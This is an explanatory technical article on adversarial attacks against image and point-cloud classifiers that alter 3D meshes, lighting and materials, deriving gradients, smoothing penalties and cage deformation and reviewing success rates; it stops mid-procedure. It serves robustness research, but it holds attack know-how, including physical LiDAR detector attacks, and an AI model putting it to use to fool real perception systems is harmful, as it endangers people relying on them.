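# Adversarial attacks on mesh geometry, lighting and material parameters

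## How a 3D scene becomes an image, and what an attacker can change in it

An adversarial attack deliberately changes the input of a machine-learning model to make the model give a wrong answer. Attacks on vision systems usually alter a finished picture. The attacker shifts the colours of individual pixels, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that an image classifier (a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a label such as "banana" to a picture) returns the wrong label. In a smaller line of research, the attacker changes the scene instead, by bending the object's surface, changing the lighting, swapping the material, or turning the object or the camera, and then takes an ordinary picture.

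*RenderBender* (Hull, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 28 works on these attacks and grouped the parts of a scene that an attacker can alter into geometry, texture, pose, illumination and sensors. Texture, the colour pattern on a surface, was the most common target, with 15 works. Seven works attacked geometry, five pose, two illumination and one the camera. Most of these experiments begin on a computer, with a list of numbers that describes the scene and a program called a renderer that computes the image from it.

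### From a mesh to a pixel

A mesh describes an object's surface with a list of vertices, which are points in 3D space, and a list of faces, which are flat triangles connecting those points. Meshes are popular in computer graphics because they represent complicated shapes compactly (Kato, Beker and colleagues, 2020, *Differentiable Rendering*). Each face has a surface normal, a vector of length one perpendicular to it. For a triangle with corners a, b and c, the normal is the cross product (b − a) × (c − a) divided by its own length. Moving one vertex therefore generally tilts every triangle that shares it.

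The simplest light source is small and very far away, like the sun. Its rays arrive parallel, so one unit vector l, pointing from the surface towards the source, gives the direction of the light everywhere in the scene. For a nearby lamp, the direction differs from place to place and the light weakens with the square of the distance. Jepson (2008), in *Light and Reflectance Models*, describes both cases and adds that the contributions of several lights sum. This makes the mathematics of lighting attacks much easier.

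What happens next depends on the material. A matte surface scatters light equally in all directions, and its albedo is the fraction of the arriving light that it sends back, with one value each for red, green and blue. For a distant light of strength one, the brightness of a pixel that shows such a surface is

pixel brightness = albedo × max(0, n·l)

where n is the surface normal. The dot product n·l equals the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. It enters because a tilted patch intercepts a narrower part of the beam than a patch that faces the light, and the maximum with zero covers patches that face away and receive nothing. A surface with albedo 0.8 has brightness 0.8 when it faces the light, 0.4 at a tilt of 60 degrees, and zero from 90 degrees on.

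An attacker can alter a pixel by changing the albedo, the normal or the light, and the effect of a given change depends on the starting values. Tilting a face that points straight at the light by 5 degrees lowers its brightness by about 0.4 per cent. If the face is already tilted by 45 degrees, tilting it another 5 degrees away from the light lowers its brightness by about 9 per cent.

The camera's position doesn't appear in this formula because a perfectly matte surface looks equally bright from everywhere. The brightness of a shiny surface depends on the viewpoint. *Surface Reflection*, a chapter of the graphics textbook *Physically Based Rendering*, gives two examples: the skin of a lemon is yellow from every side but shows a whitish highlight from some, and the light from a point on a mirror depends almost entirely on where the viewer stands. A material's reflectance function, or BRDF,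 describes this behavior in general. It gives, for every pair of directions, how much of the light arriving along one leaves along the other, and it is constant for a matte surface. A companion chapter, *Reflection Models*, lists matte paint and dull chalkboards as nearly diffuse and plastic as glossy, and notes that most real surfaces mix several kinds of reflection.

The Phong model, a common approximation that Jepson also describes, adds a term for shiny reflection to the diffuse one. Let s = −l + 2n(n·l) be the mirror direction, in which a perfect mirror at that point would send the light, and let v be the direction to the viewer. The added brightness is proportional to (s·v)^k. It peaks when the viewer is in the mirror direction and falls off around it, slowly for a rough surface (small k) and sharply for a polished one (large k). An attacker can therefore move the highlight by shifting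 the camera, even if the object and the lamp stay fixed, or by tilting the normal. Tilting the normal towards or away from the light turns the mirror direction by twice the angle of the tilt.

Real light also arrives from the sky, the walls and the floor. A renderer accounts for it by summing the diffuse formula over all directions, weighted by the light from each. *Beyond Pixel Norm-Balls* (Liu, Tao and colleagues, 2018) describes this light as a weighted sum of spherical harmonics, which are smooth functions on the sphere. Its renderer makes three simplifications that affect how realistic the images are: every surface is matte, every light is distant, and light reflects off only one surface between source and camera. Objects cast no shadows on one another.

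The last part of the scene is the camera, which has a position, an orientation and a field of view. Kato and colleagues divide the renderer's work on each pixel into two steps. The renderer first projects all the triangles onto the image plane and picks the one nearest the camera among those that cover the pixel. It then computes the colour from that triangle's material, normal and light. The second step is smooth, so a slightly different normal gives a slightly different colour. The first step chooses among separate triangles, so its result can change abruptly. If the edge of a white triangle moves past a pixel in front of a black background, the pixel changes directly from white to black.

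### The scene as the input of the model

With a renderer R and a vision model f, the whole system is

f(R(V, N, L, m, P))

where V stands for the vertices, N for the normals, L for the lighting, m for the material and P for the pose of the object or the camera. The output of f may be a label, a set of boxes around the objects that a detector finds, or an answer to a question about the picture. For a mesh, N follows from V, but some renderers accept normals as a separate input, and then an attacker can tilt them without moving a vertex. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks Beyond the Image Space*, used such a renderer, and also the ordinary 3D program Blender. The inputs differ enormously in size:

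| Symbol | What it holds | Size in one experiment |
|---|---|---|
| V | three coordinates for each vertex | more than 30,000 numbers (Liu and colleagues) |
| N | two angles for each pixel of the view | about 400,000 numbers (Zeng and colleagues) |
| L | weights of the spherical harmonics, or the strength and position of lamps | 147 numbers (Liu and colleagues); 5 numbers (Zeng and colleagues, in Blender) |
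| m | parameters of the BRDF | one set for a whole object (Zeng and colleagues) |
| P | rotation and position of the object | 6 numbers (Zeng and colleagues, in Blender) |

Let x stand for all of these physical parameters together. A pixel attack adds a disturbance δ to the renderer's output, so the model receives R(x) + δ, and the attacker can choose every pixel of δ separately. Attacks on shape, light, material and pose instead add a disturbance Δ to the renderer's input, so the model receives R(x + Δ). The picture then changes by R(x + Δ) − R(x), which limits the attacker to changes that some alteration of the scene can produce. For example, dimming a lamp simultaneously darkens every pixel that shows a surface it lights.

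The line between pixel attacks and attacks on scene parameters is not sharp. Zeng and colleagues note that any pixel attack can be read as repainting the object point by point, which changes its albedo. Liu and colleagues similarly consider attacks that print a computed texture on a real object to be variants of the pixel attack, because they treat each dot of the texture as independent of its neighbours.

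### Two ways to limit the size of a change

An attacker with no limits could replace a banana with a rifle, so researchers set a budget for how much the input can change. *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* (2022) describes the usual form, a norm-ball, which is the set of inputs within a fixed distance of the original. *SoK* (2020), an overview of defences with mathematical guarantees, lists the three common distances. The ℓ1 norm adds up the sizes of the individual changes, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change.

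A pixel norm-ball around an image I contains every image I′ with ‖I′ − I‖ ≤ ε. Liu and colleagues proposed using a parametric norm-ball instead, which contains every scene x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε, where x is the original scene. In one comparison, they let each lighting coefficient change by at most 0.1 and each surface point move by at most 0.002 along each axis. To judge how large the 0.002 limit is, one also needs the object's size in the same units.

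Metres, degrees and lamp strengths have no common scale, which is one reason Zeng and colleagues gave for measuring their attacks in the rendered image, even though they made the changes in the scene. With their differentiable renderer, they allowed each pixel to change by at most 18 brightness levels on a scale of 0 to 255. A limit on pixel changes can give very different results from a limit on scene changes. For example, if a lamp dims by a tenth, a pixel at level 250 drops to 225, which exceeds the limit of 18, though few people would find the dimming strange.

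Researchers still use the pixel norm-ball despite such complaints because it is precise and easy to compute with. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) concedes that resistance to small pixel changes does not imply resistance to more realistic attackers, but argues that a model vulnerable to small pixel changes will almost certainly be vulnerable to those attackers too.

### Goals, access and transfer

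An untargeted attack succeeds when the model gives any wrong answer, and a targeted attack only when it gives the wrong answer that the attacker chose. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) uses C(x) for the class the model predicts and y for the true class. An untargeted attack needs an adversarial input x_adv for which C(x_adv) ≠ y, and a targeted attack needs one for which C(x_adv) = y*, where y* is the class the attacker chose. An attacker may instead want a detector to miss the object.

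To search for such an input, the attacker defines a loss, a number that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal. Zeng and colleagues ran untargeted attacks that minimised the probability the model assigns to the true class. Liu and colleagues used a loss with two parts, one that falls as the model becomes less confident in the correct label and an optional one that falls as it becomes more confident in a chosen label.

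In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights, and can differentiate through it. A black-box attacker cannot see the model's internals and can at most send inputs and observe outputs. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds grey-box access for the cases in between and no-box for an attacker with neither knowledge nor direct access. The distinction is more complicated for attacks on scenes because the system includes both a renderer and the model f. An attacker may have every weight of f but have to work with a renderer, such as Blender, that doesn't provide derivatives.

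An attack transfers when it also succeeds against a model, or under conditions, that the attacker did not compute it for. Pixel attacks often transfer between models, and *The Space of Adversarial Strategies* attributes this to models trained on similar data learning similar boundaries between classes. A change to a scene can also fail to transfer to another viewpoint, another renderer or a real camera.

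### Four ways to search for a bad parameter

A differentiable renderer computes how each pixel of the image I changes with a physical parameter x, and backpropagation through the network computes how the cost C changes with each pixel. By the chain rule, the product of the two is the gradient ∂C/∂x = ∂C/∂I · ∂I/∂x. The attacker changes x by a small step in the direction that lowers the cost, renders the scene again and repeats. Pixel values can jump at the edges of triangles, so the derivative needs special treatment there, which matters most when the attacker moves vertices.

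Without derivatives, an attacker can estimate the slope of the cost function C by finite differences. The attacker renders the scene with one parameter x raised by a small amount h, renders it again with x lowered by h, and computes [C(x + h) − C(x − h)] / (2h). This works with any renderer but takes two renderings per parameter. One full estimate takes 28 renderings for 14 parameters and 60,000 for the 30,000 coordinates of a mesh with 10,000 vertices, so Zeng and colleagues updated only a random subset at each step.

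In random search, the attacker draws many settings at random from the permitted range, renders each one and keeps the one with the lowest loss. This requires no gradient and works even when the loss changes abruptly. It suits a handful of parameters, such as camera angles, but is impractical for thousands.

*Evolution strategies* also draw random settings, but in rounds. After each round, they move the centre of the draws towards the settings that scored best, and often adjust the spread, so later rounds concentrate on promising regions. The attacker still needs only the system's outputs.

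### Two claims about attacks on scenes

Zeng and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both argued that changes to a scene resemble what happens in the world more closely than pixel changes do. In the earlier paper, Zeng and colleagues suspected that such attacks are more physically plausible and therefore a more serious security concern. They suggested that a finely controlled robot could in theory set up the small rotations and shifts they computed. Liu and colleagues went further, arguing that pixels record light that has interacted with real surfaces, so a change to the light or the surface yields a natural-looking image even when the change is large, while a pixel change of the same size does not.

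The other claim comes only from Zeng and colleagues, who found it harder to attack physical parameters successfully than to attack pixels. Their explanation was that one parameter usually controls many pixels, so the attacker can't adjust each pixel separately. Liu and colleagues argue that this coupling also keeps the images looking natural. If both papers are right, attacks on physical parameters are realistic and difficult for the same reason.

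Neither claim follows from the image-formation model alone. A renderer that omits cast shadows can produce an image that no real lamp could, and moving vertices slightly may still produce a shape that nobody could manufacture. Difficulty depends on how one measures the size of a change and on how good the search is. Zeng and colleagues acknowledged that a more powerful optimiser might find more successful attacks.

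## Computing an adversarial displacement of mesh vertices

Because a mesh has tens of thousands of coordinates, attackers usually change its shape using gradients from a differentiable renderer.

### One step of the attack

In one example from Liu and colleagues, a classifier recognised a banana with 99 per cent confidence. After the attack had moved the banana's surface, it returned "slug" with 91 per cent. An attack of this kind starts from a camera, a light and a background for which the classifier labels the original object correctly. In each round, the attacker renders the mesh, reads the cost from the classifier's output, and carries the gradient back from the pixels to the face normals and from there to the vertices. Every vertex then moves a small distance against its gradient. As a formula, with γ for the step size, this is

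V ← V − γ · ∂C/∂I · ∂I/∂N · ∂N/∂V

An attack by Liu and colleagues normally took fewer than ten rounds, or a few seconds.

The factor ∂C/∂I depends only on the classifier and the image. A pixel attack uses only this factor, subtracting a multiple of it from the image. The other two factors come from the renderer.

The middle factor, ∂I/∂N, describes how brightness changes as a face tilts. With a single distant light, a matte face has brightness albedo × n·l, so the derivative with respect to n is albedo × l, and the face brightens fastest when its normal turns towards the light. Liu and colleagues use spherical harmonics to represent light arriving from all directions and differentiate those instead, but they use the resulting derivative in the same way. The gradient for each face is the sum of the contributions from all the pixels that show it. Faces on the far side of the object appear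 in no pixel, so vertices that belong only to such faces do not move.

The last factor, ∂N/∂V, describes how a normal turns when one corner of its triangle moves. Let h be the height vector, which runs from the opposite edge to the corner v by the shortest path. Then

∂n/∂v = −h nᵀ / ‖h‖²

Sliding the corner within the plane of the triangle leaves the normal unchanged, so only the perpendicular part of its displacement δ, n·δ, tilts the face. Dividing n·δ by the triangle's height gives the tilt angle in radians, for small tilts.

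Liu and colleagues print this formula without the minus sign, but a simple example shows that it needs one. The triangle with corners (0,0,0), (1,0,0) and (0,1,0) has the normal (0,0,1). The edge opposite the last corner lies on the x-axis, so h = (0,1,0) for that corner. Raising the corner by 0.1, to (0,1,0.1), changes the cross product of the two edges that start at the origin to (0,−0.1,1), so the normal tilts away from the raised corner, against h. The printed formula gives (0,+0.1,1), which would be correct if h ran from the corner to the edge, but their text defines h as running from the edge to the corner. This is presumably a misprint, since a program with the wrong sign would increase the cost function at each step.

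For one distant light, the two renderer factors combine into a short expression. The gradient of a face's brightness with respect to one of its corners is

−albedo × (l·h)/‖h‖² × n

This gradient is parallel to n, so the attack moves vertices into or out of the surface and hardly ever along it. If the light direction tilts towards the corner's side of the triangle, moving the corner outwards darkens the face. The gradient is inversely proportional to the height of the triangle, so a small triangle responds more strongly than a large one to the same displacement.

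### Why attackers subdivide the mesh first

A white mesh face lit at 45 degrees to its normal has a brightness of cos 45° = 0.707. If it tilts another 2 degrees away from the light, its brightness falls to cos 47° = 0.682. On a scale of 0 to 255, that is a drop of about 6 levels, a third of the 18 levels that Zeng and colleagues allowed.

Tilting a triangle by 2 degrees raises one corner by tan 2°, or about 0.035, times the triangle's height. If that height is 1 per cent of the object's size, the corner moves by only about 0.035 per cent of the object's size, or 1.4 millimetres on a car four metres long.

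On a coarse mesh, the same tilt requires a much larger displacement. A triangle whose height is 20 per cent of the object's size needs a displacement of 0.7 per cent of that size, or 2.8 centimetres on the car. All the pixels that show this triangle also change together, so the attacker can't brighten one part of it and darken another.

Subdivision solves both problems, and splitting a flat triangle into smaller ones doesn't alter the shape. Liu and colleagues increased their meshes to more than 10,000 vertices before attacking them, to gain degrees of freedom. A closed mesh has about twice as many faces as vertices, so 10,000 vertices give about 20,000 triangles. If 20,000 equal triangles covered a sphere, each would have a height of about 1.6 per cent of the diameter, close to the example above.

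The same arithmetic suggests that Liu and colleagues' limit of 0.002 on the movement of surface points along each axis allows fairly large changes in shading, even though the changes in shape are tiny. When they tested their renderer, they scaled every shape to fit between −1 and 1. If they used this scale for the attacks too, 0.002 is 0.1 per cent of the object's width. Raising one corner of a triangle of height 0.02 by that amount tilts it by 5.7 degrees, which darkens a white face lit at 45 degrees by about 19 levels.

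This renderer gives each face a single normal. Many graphics programs instead blend the normals of neighbouring faces to make a surface look smooth, which would weaken the effect of tilting one triangle.

### A penalty on uneven displacements

The cost function of Liu and colleagues contains no term for the quality of the surface. If the gradient pushes one vertex out and the next one in, the result is a field of small spikes, even though no vertex has moved far. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *MeshAdv*, added a penalty against this. They minimised

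L = L_adv + λ · L_smooth

where L_adv measures how far the model is from the wrong answer that the attacker wants, L_smooth measures how unevenly the vertices have moved, and λ sets the balance. For a classifier, L_adv is the cross-entropy

L_adv = −Σ_c [ y′_c log g_c + (1 − y′_c) log(1 − g_c) ]

Here g_c is the probability that the model assigns to class c, and y′_c is 1 for the target class and 0 for the others. The target's term is 2.3 when the model gives it a probability of 0.1, and 0.1 when the probability is 0.9. The equation in the paper lacks the leading minus sign, and minimising it as printed would push the model's prediction away from the target. Almost all of the paper's targeted attacks succeeded, so this too is probably a misprint.

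The smoothing term for shape is a Laplacian loss on the displacements:

L_smooth = Σ_i Σ_{q ∈ N(i)} ‖Δv_i − Δv_q‖²

Δv_i is the distance and direction that vertex i has moved from its original position, and N(i) is the set of vertices that share an edge with it. The loss is zero if all the vertices move by the same amount in the same direction. Because it squares the differences between neighbouring vertices' displacements, it favours gradual changes. Suppose one part of the surface has to end up a distance d higher than another. Along a line of vertices, a jump of d across a single edge adds ten times as much to the loss as ten edges that rise by d/10 each. The loss therefore penalises lone spikes and folds more than broad, shallow bulges. Xiao and colleagues introduced the term because freely moving vertices can change a mesh's topology, meaning how its surface is connected.

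The penalty compares the displacements of vertices rather than their positions, which matters for objects with sharp features. A penalty on positions would tend to round off the edge of an aeroplane's tail fin, because that edge is sharp to begin with. Using displacements avoids penalising the edge as long as the whole fin moves together.

The smoothing term works against the attack, because a triangle tilts only if its corners move by different amounts. The surface is too stiff to fool the model if λ is too large, and rough if λ is too small. Xiao and colleagues chose λ by binary search, which runs a whole attack with a value in the middle of a range, then continues with the upper half of the range if the attack succeeds and the lower half if it fails. Five rounds narrow the range to 1/32 of its original width. With 1,000 iterations in each round, the search needs 5,000 renderings for one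 object and one target, whereas the unpenalised attack needs ten steps or fewer.

Heatmaps from Xiao and colleagues show that vertices moved most near the camera and where the surface curves strongly, such as at edges. This pattern fits the formula for the gradient. Xiao and colleagues explain that moving a vertex in those places changes the normals, and therefore the shading, the most.

### Several views at once

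The procedure so far fools the model from one camera position. For an attack that should work from several, Liu and colleagues add up the costs for all the views, and the gradients then add up too. They print the rule for lighting; for vertices it becomes

V ← V − γ Σ_i ( ∂C/∂I_i · ∂I_i/∂N · ∂N/∂V )

where I_i is the image from camera i. Each step needs one rendering per camera. A vertex that only one camera sees follows that camera's gradient alone. Where two cameras see the same vertex, their gradients may point in opposite directions and partly cancel, so agreement becomes harder as the views multiply.

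Minimising a cost summed over views doesn't guarantee that the attack succeeds in every view. In the untargeted version of Liu and colleagues' cost, each view contributes the logarithm of the probability of the correct class, which has no lower limit. The optimisation can therefore keep moving vertices to lower this term in views that already fool the model, at the expense of views that don't. A targeted cross-entropy has less of this problem because its gradient shrinks as the target's probability approaches one.

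The target label may also differ from view to view. Liu and colleagues shaped a single jaguar mesh that the classifier labelled a cat from one side and a dog from another.

Xiao and colleagues computed attacks over 5, 10 or 15 camera angles and tested them at 20 other angles in the same range. Attacks computed over more angles succeeded more often. When they had to estimate the camera and the light, they also varied both estimates slightly at random during the optimisation. Like using several angles, this was meant to make the shape less likely to depend on one exact set of conditions.

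### Outlines and self-intersections

Liu and colleagues' gradient accounts for shading but not for visibility. It treats the set of pixels each triangle covers as fixed, on the grounds that an infinitesimal movement doesn't change it. This is true for a pixel in the middle of a triangle, but at the object's silhouette a finite step can move the boundary across a pixel, and the gradient doesn't include the resulting jump in colour.

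How much this matters depends on how the attack spreads its displacements. A round white object 200 pixels across, on a black background, covers about 31,000 pixels, of which some 630 lie along the outline. With small triangles, as in the tilt example, vertices move by 0.035 per cent of the object's size, so the outline shifts by at most 0.07 pixels and about 44 pixels jump in brightness. Their effect is small next to a change in shading across most of the object. If the triangles are twenty times as high, the same 2-degree tilt moves the outline by up to 1.4 pixels, and nearly 900 pixels may jump by perhaps 180 levels each. These jumps then change the image about as much as the shading does, and the gradient includes none of their effect. Thin objects such as bicycles have more outline for their area, so this happens at smaller displacements.

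If a search that uses this gradient finds a change of outline that fools the model, it therefore does so by chance. The search may also take a step that lowers the loss according to the shading but raises it in the actual image. Liu and colleagues list derivatives of visibility as future work. Xiao and colleagues used the Neural Mesh Renderer, which relies on a linear approximation. Liu and colleagues criticise that renderer for errors in its images and derivatives, so neither group had an exact gradient at the outline.

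The attack can also make the mesh intersect itself. If it pushes the upper surface of a thin wing down and the lower surface up, the two can pass through each other. In a narrow groove, moving the vertices outward brings the two walls together. A vertex that moves further than the height of its triangle can also fold the triangle over, so that its normal points into the object. These defects may not be visible in the rendered image because the renderer shows only the nearest surface at each pixel.

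The Laplacian loss makes folds less likely but can't rule out collisions, because it compares only vertices that share an edge. The two sides of a wing may be close together in space but many edges apart on the mesh. Hull and colleagues therefore treat additional penalties and processing after the attack as the way to repair self-intersecting meshes.

### Other ways to restrict the shape

The simplest restriction limits how far each vertex may move. Liu and colleagues limit the displacement along each axis, so each vertex stays within a small cube. *3D Adversarial Attacks Beyond Point Cloud* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) instead limits the length of the displacement, so each vertex stays within a small ball. If a displacement Δ exceeds this limit, it is shortened to the permitted length without changing its direction. Neither limit makes the surface smooth. For example, with a limit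 of 0.002 and triangles of height 0.02, moving one corner up and the opposite edge down by the full limit tilts the face by 11 degrees.

Zhang and colleagues attacked classifiers of point clouds, not images. A point cloud, such as a laser scanner records, is a list of 3D positions with no faces connecting them. Earlier attacks moved the points individually, so building the altered object required reconstructing a mesh from them. When researchers sampled new points from the reconstructed mesh, the attack's success rate usually fell from 100 per cent to below 10 per cent. Zhang and colleagues avoided the reconstruction by moving the mesh vertices directly.

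Their gradient reaches the vertices through sampled points instead of through an image. They write each sampled point as a weighted average of the corners of its triangle, λ₁v₁ + λ₂v₂ + λ₃v₃, with weights that sum to one. The gradient at the point passes to the three corners in proportion to those weights. Lighting and normals don't affect the gradient, so a tilt that changes the shading but barely moves the points is of little use to the attack. This probably helps explain why their limit was 0.1, fifty times the limit Liu and colleagues used, although the two groups may have scaled their meshes differently.

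Displacements of that size need firmer control. Zhang and colleagues started with the Chamfer distance, which takes each point on one surface, measures the squared distance to the nearest point on the other surface, and averages the results in both directions. On its own, it allowed self-intersections and "flying vertices" far from the rest of the surface. Both spoil a 3D print, and a defence can easily filter out the flying vertices as outliers. They added a Laplacian loss on positions, which pulls each vertex towards the average of its neighbours, and what they call an edge length loss, which depends on the angle θ between neighbouring faces and adds (cos θ + 1)² for every edge. This value is 0 where the two faces lie flat, 1 at a right angle, and close to 4 where one face folds back onto the other. They set the weight of the whole penalty with a binary search of ten rounds, each with 1,500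 iterations.

Another approach builds the limit into the variables. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, describe it with the formula v_i = τ(v_i⁰, Δv_i). Δv_i can take any value, and τ converts it into a vertex position inside a permitted box, so the attacker never has to cut a displacement back after a step. τ could be a function that flattens out towards the walls of the box. Their example is PhyAdv, an earlier attack on detectors that find cars in point clouds from LiDAR, a scanner that measures distances with laser beams. PhyAdv reshapes an object on the roof of a car and combines the box with a Laplacian loss on positions.

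The object starts as a sphere of only 162 vertices. Cheng and colleagues also tried 12, 42 and 642, and found that 162 worked best in their own attack. Further subdivision therefore stopped helping much earlier than it does for images, perhaps because only a few scan lines cross such an object and the sensor can't register finer detail. They also found no clear relation between the smoothness of the final mesh and the attack's success on the detector they had computed it for. In their view, box limits and smoothness penalties are inadequate proxies for physical feasibility.

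### Moving a cage instead of the surface

Cage deformation, a technique from computer animation, makes smoothness part of the way the object moves. The attacker encloses the object in a coarse frame of triangles and moves only the corners of the frame. Tang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Cage-Based Deformation for Transferable and Undefendable Point Cloud Attack*, applied it to point clouds. They express each point p_i of the object as a weighted average of the cage's corners c_j:

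p_i = Σ_j λ_ij c_j

The weights are never negative and sum to one for each point. When the attacker moves the corners by Δc_j, point i moves by Σ_j λ_ij Δc_j. For example, if a point has a weight of one half for one corner, and only that corner moves, by one centimetre, the point moves half a centimetre. No point can move further than the corner that moves most, and neighbouring points with similar weights move similarly. Backpropagation uses the same weights, so the gradient for each corner is a weighted sum of the gradients for all the points it controls.

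To build the cage, Tang and colleagues start with a sphere around the object. They divide the sphere into wedges that meet at its centre and score each wedge by the curvature and density of the points inside it. They split the outer triangle of each wedge in the top-scoring fifth into four smaller triangles. They then fit the cage to the object over 2,000 iterations, penalising uneven triangles and roughness.

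Fitting mattered more than splitting. Attacks on PointNet, a widely used point-cloud classifier, succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time with an unrefined cage and had a roughness score of 3.39. Splitting alone lowered the score only to 3.30, while fitting alone lowered it to 1.51 and raised success to 100 per cent. Using both lowered the score to 0.75 and kept success at 100 per cent. Tang and colleagues also tested the attack of Zhang and colleagues on the same classifier and collection of shapes, and measured a score of 7.46 at 96.6 per cent success.

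The cage did not always do best on other measures. Of the attacks computed against PointNet, 69 per cent also fooled a classifier called DGCNN, compared with 61 per cent for Zhang and colleagues' older method. Against PointNet++, the older method did better, with 74 per cent to the cage's 66 per cent. Mani-ADV, an attack that stretches a flat sheet mapped onto the object, distorts objects conspicuously but withstood defences far better than the cage. When PointNet had the strongest of the four defences tested, Mani-ADV still succeeded 81 per cent of the time and the cage 25 per cent.

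Tang and colleagues also asked ten people to choose the most plausible result from five attacks for each of 100 samples. The participants chose the cage's result 64.0 per cent of the time and that of the runner-up, HiT-ADV, 20.7 per cent. This is good evidence that the cage's results look better than those of the other four attacks, which did not include the method of Zhang and colleagues. It doesn't show that people would mistake the deformed objects for unaltered ones, because the participants weren't asked about that.

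Tang and colleagues tested cages only on point clouds, and the results may not carry over to images. A coarse cage can't tilt one small triangle independently of its neighbours. To tilt a region a fifth of the object's size by 2 degrees, it has to move part of the surface by about 0.7 per cent of the object's size, twenty times the displacement that a fine mesh needs. This also shifts the outline, so an attack on an image classifier would depend much more on the derivatives of visibility that Liu and colleagues left out.

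## How well displaced meshes fool image classifiers

Moving the vertices of a mesh fools 2010s image classifiers almost every time if the camera, lighting and renderer stay fixed. The success rate falls when the altered mesh is tested from a new viewpoint, in another renderer or on another classifier.

### A fixed camera and light

Xiao and colleagues report the clearest result for fixed conditions. They took models of seven kinds of object (aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bottle, chair, dining table and sofa) from PASCAL3D+, a benchmark that pairs photographs with 3D models. Each model was a single colour, so only its outline and shading showed what it was.

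They rendered the models from random directions all around the object, from level with it to directly overhead. They lit each scene with a distant light within 60 degrees of the line of sight and an even ambient light. They kept a rendering only if DenseNet and Inception-v3, two networks trained on labelled photographs from ImageNet, both gave the right label. This left 72 renderings per class, or 504 in all.

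They then attacked every rendering six times, once towards each of the other classes, for a total of 3,024 attacks per network. All the attacks on DenseNet succeeded, as did 99.8 per cent of those on Inception-v3, or 98.6 per cent counting only the hardest target for each class. Both Inception-v3 figures are consistent with about seven failures in total. Attacks that changed the surface colours of the same models did equally well, succeeding at least 98.6 per cent of the time even for the hardest targets.

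Harder targets required a more uneven displacement, which Xiao and colleagues measured with their smoothing term. The term's average value for the hardest targets was 3.6 times that for the easiest on DenseNet, and 4.8 times on Inception-v3.

Several features of the experiment helped the attacker. Xiao and colleagues had the network's weights and set no fixed limit on the displacement. They tried only six target labels of the roughly one thousand an ImageNet classifier can give. The networks had also learnt from photographs, which look unlike a mesh in one plain colour. They may therefore have recognised many of the meshes with little confidence, so that a slight change in shading would be enough to change the label. Xiao and colleagues checked only that the labels were right, not how confident the networks were.

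To test whether any roughening of the surface would work as well, Liu and colleagues compared optimised displacements with random ones, using 10,000 altered shapes and their displacement limit of 0.002. The optimised displacements fooled the classifier more often, so the direction in which each vertex moves matters as well as the distance.

Xiao and colleagues' heatmaps showed the largest displacements on strongly curved parts near the camera, where displacement affects the shading most. In one aeroplane that the classifier labelled a bicycle, neighbouring vertices on the tail fin moved in similar directions, as expected from the smoothing term. An attack that mostly reshapes the side facing the camera should weaken as the camera moves round the object.

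### New viewpoints

The multi-view tests of Xiao and colleagues measured this weakening. The percentages are targeted success rates at the 20 horizontal camera directions that the attack had not used:

| Range of directions | 5 training views | 10 training views | 15 training views |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 degrees | 67% | 73% | 79% |
| 35 degrees | 45% | 58% | 74% |
| 60 degrees | 28% | 38% | 48% |

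Success falls as the range of camera angles widens, and the gaps between training views explain only part of the fall. Success drops from 67 per cent with five views over 15 degrees to 58 per cent with ten over 35 and 48 per cent with fifteen over 60, although all three average one view every 3 to 4 degrees. A likely reason is that cameras further apart require conflicting displacements.

Liu and colleagues found far less transfer between views. For each shape, they sampled 500 random views that the classifier labelled correctly, computed an attack on one or five of them, and tested the altered shape on other views. Attacks computed on one view fooled the classifier in 0.6 per cent of views, and attacks computed on five fooled it in 3.6 per cent. These rates may be slightly too high, because the table caption refers to unseen views but the text describes a test on all the views. If the results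 include the views used to compute the attacks, those views could account for 0.2 of the 0.6 percentage points and 1.0 of the 3.6.

The biggest difference between the two experiments is probably the range of views. Xiao and colleagues tested only camera positions within the arc they had trained on, which covered at most 60 degrees. Five random views from all around an object would usually be tens of degrees apart. From behind, most of the displaced faces are out of sight and the object looks the same as before. In the table above, success with five training views falls from 67 to 28 per cent as the arc widens from 15 to 60 degrees.

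The number of views also matters. Liu and colleagues used at most five, the smallest number that Xiao and colleagues tried. The loss functions differ too, and Liu and colleagues' untargeted loss is more likely to favour views that already fool the classifier. Xiao and colleagues' smoothing term may also help, because a broad patch of altered shading on a matte surface looks much the same after the camera turns a little. A pattern of small, separately tilted triangles is more easily disrupted, since each pixel may then show a different triangle.

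That last effect depends on image resolution, because at low resolution several triangles share a pixel and their tilts partly average out. The two groups rendered at different sizes, which could also explain part of the difference in their results. Neither group varied these factors one at a time, so how much each contributes is unknown. Their results are compatible, though. A displaced mesh can fool a classifier over a modest arc if the attacker trains on many views within it, but there is no evidence that one shape can do so from all sides.

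### Another renderer

Both groups' renderers leave out cast shadows and light that bounces between surfaces. Mitsuba, a slower photorealistic renderer, computes them. Xiao and colleagues re-rendered their altered meshes in Mitsuba with the same camera and light, and gave the images to the same classifiers.

DenseNet returned a wrong label for 59.8 per cent of the images and Inception-v3 for 60.9 per cent. The rate varied a lot with the target of the original attack. Inception-v3 gave a wrong label for 83.3 per cent of the meshes aimed at "bicycle" but only 32.1 per cent of those aimed at "chair". After the change of renderer, the classifiers rarely returned the label the attacker had chosen. A targeted attack depends on a precise pattern of shading, which shadows and reflected light disturb, often without restoring the original shading.

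The figure of about 60 per cent lacks a control. Xiao and colleagues chose scenes that were classified correctly in the simpler renderer, but they don't give the error rate for unaltered meshes in Mitsuba alongside these results. Some of the errors may therefore come from the change of renderer rather than the displacement.

In a realistic case, the attacker wouldn't know the exact camera position or light either. Xiao and colleagues proposed a procedure for this. The attacker needs the object's mesh, a photorealistic image of the scene, a mask that marks which pixels the object covers, and access to the classifier. There are four steps:

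1. Estimate the camera. The attacker renders the object's silhouette with the differentiable renderer and adjusts the camera until the silhouette matches the mask. Lighting has no effect on a silhouette, so this works before the light is known.
2. Estimate the light. With the camera fixed, the attacker adjusts five distant lights and an ambient light until the rendered object resembles the one in the photorealistic image.
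3. Compute the altered mesh under these estimates, changing both slightly at random during the optimisation, until the classifier gives the target label with high confidence.
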